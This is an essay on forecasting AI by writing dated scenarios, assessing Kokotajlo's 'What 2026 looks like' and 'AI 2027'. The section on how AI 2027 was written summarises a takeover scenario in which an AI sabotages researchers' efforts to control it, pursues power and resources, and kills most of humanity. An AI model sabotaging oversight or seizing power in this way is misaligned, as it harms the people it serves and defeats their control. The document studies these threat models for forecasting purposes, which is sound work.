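# Forecasting AI by Writing Scenarios, and Whether It Improves the Writer's Judgement

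## What a written scenario is and what it is supposed to do for its writer

A scenario forecast is a single story of the future, with dates, that gives its author's best guess at what will happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is mostly responsible for making the form familiar in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) narrates five years of AI development one year at a time. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) does the same at much greater length for the arrival of AI that outperforms people at every task. Companies, armies and climate scientists had already used scenarios for decades, often with other aims.

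Most of the debate over these stories is about whether a gripping narrative informs or misleads readers, but Kokotajlo also claims that writing one helps the writer. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun on jasmi.news, his advice to anyone who wants a better model of the future was to "force yourself to write a year-by-year recounting" of it, because the writer then runs into questions that would not otherwise come up. If he is right, working out dates and plot details teaches a writer something that abstract argument about the same subject does not.

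### Stories, plans and separate questions

In a scenario forecast, later events follow from earlier ones. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then took it as given and wrote one of 2023, and so on. In his entry for 2025, AI systems learn to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts. If he changed that, he would have to rewrite his entry for 2026, in which companies use the same technology to build assistants that do serious economic work.

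Scenario planning means writing several contrasting futures, usually without probabilities, and testing plans against all of them. Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, cites an article by the economist Anton Korinek with three such futures: business as usual, artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) in about 20 years, and AGI in about five. A finance ministry could test its pension rules against each and choose rules that work in all three, without deciding which future to expect. Planners have to keep the number of futures small because the possible combinations multiply fast. Convergence Analysis also describes work by Kilian and colleagues, who listed 14 features of the AI future, such as which region leads and how fast the transition goes. The possible values combined into 15,116,544 scenarios, which the researchers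 reduced to four using an expert survey and a computer.

Other forecasters put probabilities on separate questions without telling a story. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. For *Wave 2* (2025), the institute surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting) and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. One question asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, by 2030 and by 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. The median expert put the chance for 2040 at 60%, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Respondents did not have to explain how this would happen or what else would be happening in the world that year.

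In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2020) described scenario planning and probabilistic forecasting as "often seen to be at philosophical loggerheads" and argued for reconciling them. Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman pursue the same goal in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. They object that scenario planning gives policymakers no idea which future is likelier, while forecasting tournaments produce probabilities only for questions so narrow that the answers are of little use in isolation. They propose breaking scenarios down into early signals, turning the signals into forecasting questions, and feeding the resulting probabilities back into the scenarios.

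A scenario forecast combines elements of both these traditions without fitting fully into either. Its author connects events, as a planner does, and commits to one version of them, as a forecaster does, but seldom assigns each event a probability. This makes it much harder to judge later how well the author did.

### Guessing and storytelling

Sun told Kokotajlo that some critics regard *AI 2027* as plain science fiction. Kokotajlo answered that most fiction is meant to entertain or prove a point, whereas he was trying to guess what would happen. He had written in *What 2026 looks like* that most authors start with an ending in mind and arrange the story to reach it, while real events run from past to future and aren't arranged to prove anything.

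The distinction was not obvious even to people who had signed up to write forecasts. The 2021 story began as a vignette, a short scenario of the kind people write in a few hours at a workshop. Kokotajlo recalls that some participants, like him, wrote dated timelines, but many others invented a character and described, say, a day in 2035 on which she talks to her AI husband. Such a piece can be vivid, and even right about 2035, but its author predicts almost nothing about the years in between.

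Still, the distinction depends on the author's intent, which outsiders cannot easily see. Sun mentions the computer scientist Ben Recht, who holds that people always frame scenarios and expert surveys to advance their own goals. Kokotajlo himself says that the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote *AI 2027* several times to make it more engaging, but that the events in it remained the team's best guess. Based on the remark about direction, an outsider could at least ask for drafts that show whether the author had settled on the ending before writing the middle.

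### Four claims in one

"Writing scenarios improves your thinking" could mean at least four things, and a writer might well get one of the benefits without the others.

Better judgement could mean that the writer notices new considerations. While writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI about a race between AI companies, Kokotajlo realised that once one company pulls ahead, those a couple of months behind gain an incentive to raise a fuss about safety and call for regulation. He told jasmi.news that he would not have had the thought otherwise. He is better placed than anyone to say so, but a person who spends months on a subject by any method will have new ideas. Better evidence would be a comparison of the considerations the writer listed before and after writing, or a second group of people who spent the same hours on ordinary argument and came up with less. Somebody other than the writer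 should also judge whether the new idea matters.

Better judgement could also mean that the writer discovers gaps and contradictions in their thinking. Someone can believe for years that AI will transform the economy gradually without noticing that they can't say how any given year leads to the next. Kokotajlo quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris describing a similar difficulty. Shlegeris did not know how to write a single consistent, plausible trajectory "for anything except a ridiculously fast takeoff", meaning a very sudden jump in AI abilities. Evidence of this benefit would be a particular step that a writer could not fill in, followed by a change in the plan or belief that depended on it. Getting stuck may reflect the writer's ignorance more than any flaw in the plan, but that is less likely if several people working separately get stuck at the same place.

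Showing that writing scenarios makes people's probabilities more accurate is much harder. Kokotajlo and his colleagues write in the foreword to *AI 2027* that painting the whole picture makes them "realize that a possibility is more or less likely", but their new estimates may not be more accurate. To show an improvement, a researcher would have to collect people's probabilities on definite questions, pick some of those people at random to write scenarios, ask everyone again, wait for the outcomes, and score both groups. Writing scenarios could also make the probabilities less accurate, since psychologists have found in experiments that merely imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely.

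A dated scenario leaves a record almost automatically. Kokotajlo points out that two people who have each written one, even a page long, can find when their stories diverge and later see whose was closer to what happened. He is disappointed in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an optimistic essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, partly because it has no dates. A record makes learning possible, but showing that a writer learned from it would take claims specific enough for two graders to agree on, actual grading, and then some change in how the writer forecasts.

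A forecasting tournament produces a record designed for checking accuracy. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of their questions had definite answers, and superforecasters and subject experts had done about equally well on them. Making the same comparison with written scenarios would require first deciding what each writer had actually predicted.

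### Keeping score

Calibration, one of several measures of forecasting accuracy, is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely come true. Checking this takes a lot of forecasts. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) used 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament, far more than someone who writes one scenario every few years will ever make.

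Many forecasters start with a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. Joseph Matveyenko, one of the accurate forecasters interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, starts with historical data to find a base rate and then adjusts it. Comparable cases are hard to find for AI. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the only base rate the interviewer could offer for the Millennium Prize question was that mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems. The largest questions have no comparable cases. Convergence Analysis observes, for example, that nobody can count how often humanity has come safely through the arrival of transformative AI. A person can write a scenario without comparable cases, which is part of the appeal of scenarios and also a reason to be careful with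 them.

The Brier score is the squared error of a probability forecast, and lower is better. On the version that runs from 0 to 2, the scorer takes each possible answer, subtracts what happened (1 if that answer was right, 0 if it was wrong) from the probability the forecaster gave it, squares the difference, and adds up the results. Take a forecast of 60% for yes, which implies 40% for no. When the answer is yes, the score is

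(0.6 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32.

If a forecaster gives yes a 60% chance and the answer is no, the score is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. A forecaster who is completely confident scores 0 if right and 2 if wrong, and one who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.5. Some people count only one of the two squares, which halves all these numbers. Convergence Analysis reports a score of 0.207 for yes-or-no questions about AI on the forecasting site Metaculus, which appears to be halved. If so, the full score would be 0.414, somewhat better than the 0.5 from always answering 50%.

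A story contains no probabilities to put into a scoring formula. Treating each event as a claim of 100% certainty would be harsh and would misrepresent the writer. Kokotajlo said in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) that he had been guessing at a plausible continuation for each year, without being confident "that every single thing in this thing is going to happen".

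### The trouble with a long story

He could hardly have been confident of that, because several events together can never be more probable than any one of them alone (the conjunction rule). Suppose a story has ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before. The probability that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With twenty such steps, it falls to about 1%. Every detail the writer adds makes the complete story less likely, though it may well make the story feel more real, to the writer as much as to anyone.

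Earlier events in a well-made story make later ones more likely, so a critic who estimates each step's probability in isolation and multiplies the results will usually get too low a number. But the full story is unlikely however its probability is calculated, and Kokotajlo concedes that the chance of literally this scenario happening is "extremely small".

An improbable scenario can still be worth writing, because a story can fail as a whole and still be mostly right. If each of the ten steps has an 80% chance of coming true, and a miss at one step does not affect the rest, the chance that at least eight come true is about 68%. This estimate is generous, since in a real scenario an early miss often spoils what follows. A lesson can also be far more probable than the story it came from. Kokotajlo's thought about trailing companies and regulation applies in any future where one company pulls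 ahead, whatever else happens. Every detailed history is improbable beforehand, including the one that actually occurs, so low probability alone is no reason to prefer another equally detailed story, though it is a strong reason not to stake a plan on one.

Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, described a subtler difficulty on a podcast, AXRP's *50* (2026). If there is a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens, a writer who always picks the most likely next step will write "nothing strange" every month. Over two years, though, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, so the resulting history is probably too calm. Lifland thinks his team perhaps should have included more strange events, though he says any particular one would be very unlikely and would give critics something to mock.

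### The likeliest year and the middle year

A similar gap opens up over dates. In the terms that the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* uses, the modal year is the single year in which an event is most likely to arrive, and the median is the date by which it has a 50% chance of having arrived. They can lie years apart. Here is an invented forecast, made in early 2026, for some milestone:

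| Year | Chance it arrives that year | Chance it has arrived by year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| 2030 | 8% | 63% |
| Later or never | 37% | n/a |

The most likely year for the milestone is 2027, but there is a 70% chance that it will not have arrived by the end of that year, and the median is 2029. Forecasts of new technology are often lopsided like this because an event can come only a little sooner than expected but may come decades later.

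When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team had kept 2027 in the title because it was still the single year Kokotajlo thought most likely, and because changing it "would be annoying". He suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The team had therefore spent months working out in detail a story that moved faster than their median forecasts.

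Journalists then compared different kinds of figures. The Washington Post compared Kokotajlo's new median with the old modal year, 2027, according to the AI Futures Project, and other newspapers compared that year with the output of the team's new forecasting model. By January 2026 his median had moved to December 2030, which was more than three years later than the old modal year but about two and a half years later than his old median.

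## "What 2026 Looks Like": a year-by-year forecast written in 2021

Kokotajlo's first widely read scenario began at a two-day online workshop in June 2021. He ran it with Katja Grace for AI Impacts, a small think tank that tries to forecast the future of AI. In his announcement, *Vignettes workshop* (2021), he planned for participants to write plausible future histories, criticise the implausible parts of each other's, then revise and repeat. One of his sample criticisms was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" Participants did not need literary talent or even realistic views, since they would write down whatever views they had and improve them.

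AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) aimed to help participants understand their own views better, and adding a vignette to the public collection was optional. Its first stated purpose was to check that abstract views about AI "have plausible concrete instantiations", especially views about how humanity might die out and proposals for keeping it safe. Writers were expected to keep revising until complaints about realism subsided.

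Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that he must have written a first version in a couple of hours at the workshop and then worked on it half-time for about two months. He posted *What 2026 looks like* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, on 6 August, six weeks after the workshop, so two months may be a slight overestimate. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, calls it "a scrappy post he wrote over a weekend workshop". A good forecast is less surprising when a specialist has spent several weeks on it, so the post would be much stronger evidence for the power of storytelling if Nardo were right.

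### Writing forwards

Kokotajlo built each year on the one before, hoping to avoid the usual habit of arranging a story to reach a chosen ending. He also wanted to be more concrete than most serious discussion of AI's future, which was about abstractions such as how fast GDP would grow or whether one AI project or many would end up in front. He admired some more concrete stories by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, but they had no dates, durations or numbers.

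At each step of writing *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo asked himself "but actually though, what would really happen in this situation?" He wrote that this made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future". At many points he thought what he had written was implausible, but he couldn't think of anything better and moved on. This is fairly good evidence that writing exposes gaps in the writer's knowledge, because he reported it before anyone could know how the forecast would turn out. The evidence would be better if he had marked the doubtful places in the yearly entries, so that someone could check whether his doubts fell on the parts that later proved wrong.

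The forecast's biggest gap is its ending. He had intended to continue until the story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc.", but the published story stops at 2026. In a note written after ChatGPT's release, he explained that AI takes over in his unfinished 2027 draft and that he had found takeover "difficult and confusing" to write about. OpenAI hired him about a year after the post. According to Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, the job limited what he could say in public, so the promised sequel did not appear.

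In 2021 his median forecast for advanced AI was around 2029, about two years after the takeover in his story. In his note, he attributes the 2027 takeover to "the underlying trends/models" that he used as a skeleton, and he describes the story as "flesh on those bones". His forecasts moved earlier over the following year or so, but he credits most of that to public information. He gives no example of a probability that changed because he wrote the story.

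In the note, he also complains that many readers who thought advanced AI was more than 20 years away had told him the story seemed about right. He thought they had failed to notice that AI systems with the abilities he described for 2026 would be close to taking over. If he is right, two people can agree on every event in a story and still disagree about what it implies.

### What would the chatbots say?

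Kokotajlo's main example of learning by writing is a passage in his entry for 2026 on what he called "chatbot class consciousness". The, phrase comes from the Marxist term for workers' awareness of their shared position. By that point in the story, hundreds of millions of people were talking to chatbots regularly. He had to say what they talked about, and it occurred to him that many would ask the chatbots what they felt, which raised the question of how the chatbots would answer.

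In the forecast, companies train chatbots to give answers that users like. Users are disappointed by a chatbot that knows nothing about what it is, so training favours chatbots that can describe themselves accurately. A chatbot that gives the same person contradictory accounts of its feelings embarrasses the company, so training also favours a consistent account. Whenever a chatbot offends some group, people share screenshots, and the company adjusts the training until the chatbot gives an approved answer.

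Some companies then try to stop their chatbots from claiming to have feelings. Users find this boring and get around it with euphemisms, such as "anticipation of negative reward" for pain. As a compromise, the companies let the chatbot talk about its feelings as much as the user likes, once it has explained that the subject is controversial and linked to some scientific discussion. The most striking replies go viral, and millions more people ask similar questions hoping for similar replies. By the end, chatbots are telling people that some things are painful for them, that the system is rigged, and that what they want most is world peace. Kokotajlo left open whether any of this would reflect real feelings, writing only that if anyone knew the answer in 2026, they would be unable to convince anybody else.

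In a 2026 interview with Clara Collier of Asterisk, Kokotajlo graded the passage "partly right, partly wrong". Companies did at first train chatbots to deny having feelings, and some later moved away from this. Anthropic, for instance, wrote a constitution that describes a character for its chatbot Claude in some detail. But Kokotajlo had expected companies to change because they were competing for users, and Collier objected that Anthropic seemed to have acted out of conviction. He agreed that he had probably put too much weight on market forces. He had also missed a feedback loop in which people post chatbots' strange remarks about themselves online, and later chatbots are trained on the posts and make more such remarks. Nardo counts the passage as a success, but only by reducing it to the claim that chatbots would talk about their feelings and companies would shape what they said.

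This is about as good an example of finding a new consideration as a single anecdote can be. The passage is public and dates from 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and its subject did become important. Only Kokotajlo can say whether he would have thought of it anyway, but his account is believable, because the question arises only once hundreds of millions of people are talking to chatbots, which in 2021 was still a forecast. Someone arguing about GDP growth would have had little reason to consider the question.

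Yet he wrote an equally detailed chain of events about propaganda using the same method, and most of it did not happen.

### How the forecast held up

The most systematic check is Jonny Spicer's *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). In February 2025, Spicer went through the entries for 2022 to 2024 and graded 35 statements that could reasonably count as predictions.

| Spicer's grade | Entry for 2022 | Entry for 2023 | Entry for 2024 | All three |
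|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Statements graded | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

Over half of the predictions were right, which is impressive for a story whose author expected reality to "diverge quickly" from it. Accuracy fell for later years, from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of sixteen for 2024. Spicer also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Every clear error scored at least 3, so Kokotajlo had not missed anything that experts agreed on at the time.

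These grades are rough. Spicer spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland, who was then writing *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. The prediction that "the hype is building" counts for as much as a numerical estimate of computing power. Spicer also had an OpenAI model, o3-mini, find and grade the predictions. It found two that Spicer had missed, including a claim about 2022 that Kokotajlo had put in his entry for 2024. Its grades differed from Spicer's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2, though it could not search the web and had no information from after October 2023.

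The best hits are about how AI developers would build and pay for their systems:

- **Training costs.** Kokotajlo wrote that by 2023 the biggest models would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and that revenue would cover this within a year or so. Collier pointed out that companies did spend over $100 million on training runs that year, and that OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of more than $2 billion by the end of it.
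- **Chain-of-thought reasoning.** In the entry for 2024, AI systems write a "stream of consciousness" in which each step leaves notes for the next. Developers now call this chain of thought. He expected it to work less well than people hoped that year.
- **Inference scaling.** For 2025 he wrote that "Making models bigger is not what's cool anymore" and that developers would instead let models run for longer before answering. Collier singled this out as a striking success.
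- **The largest training run.** His figure for 2024 was 5×10²⁵ operations. A commenter on Spicer's evaluation suggested comparing it with Grok-2, a model that took about 3×10²⁵.

The prediction about chip export controls is harder to grade. In the entry for 2024, Kokotajlo describes the United States and China as "in a full-on chip battle now, with export controls and tariffs". That was true in 2024, and he did not say when the battle had begun. But the United States had restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, so Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, lists the prediction as an error, and Collier also says that Kokotajlo was two years late.

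Graders have also reached opposite conclusions about the same sentence. For 2024 Kokotajlo wrote, "We don't see anything substantially bigger." Spicer called this one of the most impressive predictions in the post. Collier told Kokotajlo that it had not come true, because companies did train some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo did not argue. Spicer and Collier may have had different ideas of how much bigger counts as "substantially".

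Other misses are clearer. Kokotajlo expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened. Spicer found that seven had opened since 2022, but only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI and none could make the most advanced ones. Kokotajlo did forecast a shortage for 2026, but he expected a new one that would surprise manufacturers who thought they had caught up. He also thought excitement about AI would fade in 2024 because most people who wanted chatbots would already be using them. His entry for 2024 mentions "Harris' election" in passing, but Donald Trump won.

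The forecast was most wrong about propaganda. In the story, governments and political campaigns train AI systems to change people's opinions, and by 2026 the internet has split into territories controlled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. Mormons set up a "Christian Coalition" with its own email client, social network and payment processor. Kokotajlo told Asterisk that he "basically missed this", though he thinks AI propaganda is very hard to measure because the people behind it don't publish their results. His best explanation is that in 2021 many technology companies seemed to be using their moderation rules to favour the left, and he assumed they would do this more as their tools improved. Instead they did it less, and some began to support Trump. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum had especially liked the discussion of propaganda, writing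 that it "feels like an important model".

The last entry is for 2026, which is now nearly over. Kokotajlo wrote that the "age of the AI assistant has finally dawned", and both he and Collier think he got this right. He also wrote that AI would not yet have accelerated world economic growth. In October, Todd (2026) confirmed in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had had no large effect on GDP or employment.

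But AI became far more capable than he described. In his entry for 2025, AI systems "aren't smart enough to generate any particularly helpful new ideas" about AI safety, and none of the yearly entries mentions AI doing mathematics. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Spicer already suspected in early 2025 that the post was too pessimistic about what AI would be able to do. Graders who check a story claim by claim cannot penalise its author for omissions.

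Nardo judged in December 2026 that the technical forecasts had held up but the political and cultural ones mostly had not. Spicer had the same impression almost two years earlier. The two opinions are not fully independent, since Nardo cites both Spicer's evaluation and Kokotajlo's interview.

### Where the accuracy came from

None of the graders compared storytelling with other forecasting methods, and Kokotajlo himself gives storytelling little credit for his accuracy. He told jasmi.news that the post had done so well because he had followed the field for some time with forecasting in mind, knew the relevant trends, and understood the technology well enough to guess how people would react to it. He thought "dozens of people in the world" could have done as well, but most were busy building AI or trying to make it safe. He told Asterisk that he had looked at existing technology, asked what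 the obvious next step was, and "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years".

Several of his numbers came from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In his entry for 2025, the cost of training a given model has fallen a hundredfold since 2020, tenfold from cheaper computing and tenfold from better methods. He notes there that he is "basically just using" Cotra's forecast, with somewhat faster progress and somewhat lower spending. He also extended a trend in her work to predict that models would reach trillions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). He could have made these predictions in a spreadsheet, without writing a scenario.

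The story correctly predicted when AI assistants would arrive but was wrong about how developers would build them. In the story, developers train language models to play Diplomacy by 2025 and use the same technique to build the assistants of 2026. In fact, an AI called Cicero was already playing Diplomacy well in 2022, at least against people who did not know it was an AI, and developers built their assistants by training models on mathematics, programming and web research instead. If Kokotajlo's forecast for 2026 had really depended on the events he described for 2025, this mistake should have made it wrong too. More likely, he already expected developers to combine language models with the trial-and-error training used for games, and added Diplomacy as a concrete example.

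He learned from the mistake. When a commenter on Spicer's evaluation asked what he would change about the years still to come, he mainly mentioned putting less emphasis on video games. A year later he explained that having an AI watch a game in real time takes a lot of expensive computing, and a company would earn little from offering it. He told Asterisk that he "should have done more napkin math" on the business side. He could use that lesson in his next forecast, and he could hardly have learned it without a written record of what he had expected.

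Kokotajlo's colleagues now rely heavily on explicit models. The team's best guess in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) is that extrapolating trends with numbers has a better track record than intuition alone, though their overall forecasts still draw on both. In 2026 he described scenarios as a complement to ordinary forecasting, which he encourages everybody to do. The hits and misses in his 2021 post fit this view. Trends in computing power continued for years, while the political trend behind his propaganda forecast reversed, and writing a detailed story about each did not help him tell which would last.

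Other people have made some of the same correct predictions without writing a story. In a March 2025 article, Todd asked whether four known drivers of AI progress would continue. He predicted that agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) would be "the next stage of scaling" and that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while. This forecast was much easier than Kokotajlo's, because Todd was looking less than two years ahead and chatbots were already widely used.

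### The forecasts nobody remembers

People discuss *What 2026 looks like* because it turned out well, but judging the method also requires knowing about the other vignettes. AI Impacts ran two small workshops and lists only "a subset" of the results. The organisers say they had no systematic way of choosing an unbiased selection of scenarios. AI Impacts' *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021), which includes works from the project, is also an "incomplete collection", and most of the project's pieces in it are drafts. Nobody has published a count of the vignettes or graded them all.

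One forgotten scenario is in the comments under *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, the forum version of the announcement. In it, AI becomes good at generating ideologies, fanatics crowd out researchers, neighbours fight small civil wars, and society struggles to make chips as good as before. Technology then stagnates for many years. The scenario has no dates, but nothing like it has happened so far.

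Even a useless method will produce some successes if enough people try it. Suppose 20 people write scenarios and each has a 10% chance of doing as well as Kokotajlo by luck. The probability that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Luck alone is a poor explanation for Kokotajlo's success, because he made many separate predictions and Collier recalls that few people in 2021 were saying some of the things he got right. But picking the most successful scenario afterwards makes its method look better than it is, even when the author is skilled.

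A fairer sample would include every forecast due by a certain date, whether or not anyone remembered it. *2025 in AI predictions* goes partway by collecting various people's predictions for specific dates. It marks several as false, including one that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test, by the end of 2025, when the best score was 37.2%.

A similar problem is that graders have scored only the calmer and easier part of Kokotajlo's forecast, because he published only the years before the AI takeover in his draft for 2027. He also expected a singularity, meaning runaway technological change, between 2027 and 2029. These were the project's boldest claims, and by January 2026 his median date for AGI was after 2029.

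In the post he challenged future critics to produce a scenario they had written in 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. That is a fair reply to someone who mocks the Mormon internet in hindsight, but it does not help to show whether the post's accuracy came from writing a scenario or from his own skill as a forecaster. A list of dated predictions written that same month, before he started the story, would help most. It would probably have included the figures for computing power, but might well have left out what chatbots would say about their feelings.

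## How AI 2027 was written and what its authors say they learned

In April 2025 Kokotajlo announced *AI 2027*, which finished the story he had abandoned in 2021. He wrote in the announcement that he had "chickened out" of going past 2026 the first time. This time he had a team, the AI Futures Project. Lifland told AXRP that many people talked about AI taking over but weren't "really gaming out what that would actually look like".

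AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company a few months ahead of its competitors. Through 2026 its AI systems get better at programming and speed up its research. In early 2027 they can do nearly all of the company's coding, and China steals a copy. The AI then does more and more of the design of better AI. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their efforts to control it, someone quits and leaks the warnings to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and the AI builds successors that serve its own goals, has robots build a new economy, and in 2030 kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes a few extra months, switches to a safer way of building AI and gets one that does what people want,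 and humanity goes on to settle the solar system.

### Two drafts, about 25 games and a rewrite

Lifland wrote a first version in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later, and Romeo Dean, a student, worked part-time on computing power and security. They wrote one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had in 2021. Then, according to the front page of *AI 2027*, they scrapped the draft and wrote a new one. Kokotajlo dates the draft that became the published scenario to December 2024.

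When the writers reached the strangest parts of 2027, they stopped and ran tabletop exercises, games in which people play governments, companies and other actors and take turns deciding what each does next. They considered writing up one of the games, but instead wrote their own story and borrowed ideas from the games. The front page puts the number of exercises at about 25. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page has "more than a dozen" in one place and over 30 in another, perhaps because the team kept running them. The games start in April 2027, before the vote and both endings. The team considers that month the last point at which its story "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction".

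The team sent the draft out in late December 2024, and more than 100 people commented. The reviewers who agreed to be named include Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about current AI, though reviewing the draft did not imply agreeing with the result. The writers then spent a couple of months revising while Alexander rewrote the text, and the front page credits him with "the fun parts of the story".

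Some details were little more than guesses. An early draft had SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, becoming law, which did not happen. For the 2028 presidential election, the team asked people who worked in Washington, found that nobody knew, and picked JD Vance.

Kokotajlo gave jasmi.news two estimates of the work behind *AI 2027*. One was five people working full-time for more than half a year, and the other was five people for a year. That is between two and a half and five person-years. His 2021 post took about one person-month, so *AI 2027* took roughly 30 to 60 times as much work.

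The scenario's length also made it hard to change, whereas a one-page scenario can simply be replaced. Dean's forecasts of computing power were ready early, and the team could adjust those numbers without disturbing the plot. The forecasts of when AGI would arrive, and how fast AI would improve after that, came later. They influenced the spacing of some milestones, but moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting much of it. Lifland explained in a reply under *Comments on AI 2027*, a critical post on LessWrong, that Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the project began. By the time his median moved later, the team had spent over a year on the story and did not want to redo it to reflect whatever they had learned about dates.

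### What the authors say writing taught them

Sun asked Kokotajlo for something he had discovered while writing *AI 2027*. He gave two examples, but the first came from the unpublished scenario he had written at OpenAI, and the second, about lie detectors, came from a tabletop exercise rather than from writing. He was answering off the cuff and may have forgotten better examples.

In the OpenAI example, he thought trailing companies would start calling for safety rules. While several companies are level, each has a reason to resist rules that would slow it down, because it might still win. Once one company's AI starts to improve itself, a competitor two months behind may never catch up, so its best hope is for somebody to slow the leader. The public would then hear many more safety warnings, even if nobody at these companies had changed their mind about the danger.

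This was new to Kokotajlo, but the general idea is old. Businesses have often lobbied for rules that would hurt a stronger competitor, and an economist might have told him the same thing. The idea is also incomplete, because a rule that slows every company equally leaves the leader in front. A trailing company gains most from rules that hit the leader harder. One that still hopes to catch up may oppose any rules at all, and the leader may welcome rules expensive enough to keep others out. Someone could test the idea by comparing what companies said about regulation before and after they fell behind. Even then, some companies calling for rules might sincerely believe the rules are needed.

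Kokotajlo's own account is the only evidence that the idea came from writing. His job at OpenAI involved scenario planning, so he would have been thinking about races between companies anyway. Readers can see how the thought arises in his 2021 passage about chatbots, but they can't do that with this scenario because it is unpublished. His account is still plausible. It is easy to discuss only the winner when arguing abstractly about an AI race, but someone writing the story month by month has to decide what the losers do.

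Lifland has a better example. The team tried for a while to write a slowdown ending that would turn out well even if two or three extra months were not enough to make AI safe, but every version needed assumptions about international politics that they could not make realistic. In the ending they published, a few months are enough, and Lifland accepts that humanity gets luckier in it than it should.

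Several people got stuck on a specific step in a hopeful plan, and this changed what they published. In conversation, someone can say that the world would slow down for as long as necessary without explaining what China does in the meantime. The implications of their failure are less clear. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, finds even the existing slowdown ending too hopeful and counts "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in it. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, suspects instead that the writers underrate international coordination. If she is right, they may have got stuck because they knew more about AI than about diplomacy.

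Writing the story also forced the team to decide what a disobedient AI would want. They didn't know, so they listed hypotheses, published the list as a supplement and used one in the story. Their AI comes to value resources, power and other things that help with almost any goal as ends in themselves. Lifland recalls giving this about a 10% or 20% chance. The list is probably more useful than the hypothesis they chose, and they might never have written it if they hadn't needed an answer for the plot.

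But a writer can date an event without thinking much about the timing. In the race ending, AI becomes vastly superhuman in December 2027 and waits until 2030 to kill people. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked why it would wait two years. Lifland suggested that it would wait until it was certain it could survive without human help, then admitted, "I don't think we thought that much about the exact timing." He puts the chance that an AI in this position would kill everyone at less than 50%, though many of the authors put it close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

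All this evidence is the writers' own testimony, most of it from after publication. If they published the draft they scrapped, outsiders could partly check that testimony by seeing which ideas appeared only in the second version. They still couldn't tell whether those ideas came from the writing, the games or the reviewers.

### Finding the point where two stories diverge

People who disagree about AI often compare the years in which they expect AGI, but if one says 2030 and the other 2045, they still don't know what they disagree about. Kokotajlo recommends comparing dated scenarios to find out. The scenarios might be nearly the same for three years, after which one has AI rapidly improving itself and the other has it slowly transforming the economy. The writers can then stop arguing about the first three years and focus on what follows, and they know roughly when events will start to show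 who was right.

*Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes an exercise that makes the comparison more exact. Participants wrote scenarios in five stages, from the present to artificial superintelligence, then reviewed and revised them in groups of three. The organisers asked them to give their own median date for superintelligence if they had seen another person's scenario come true up to a given stage.

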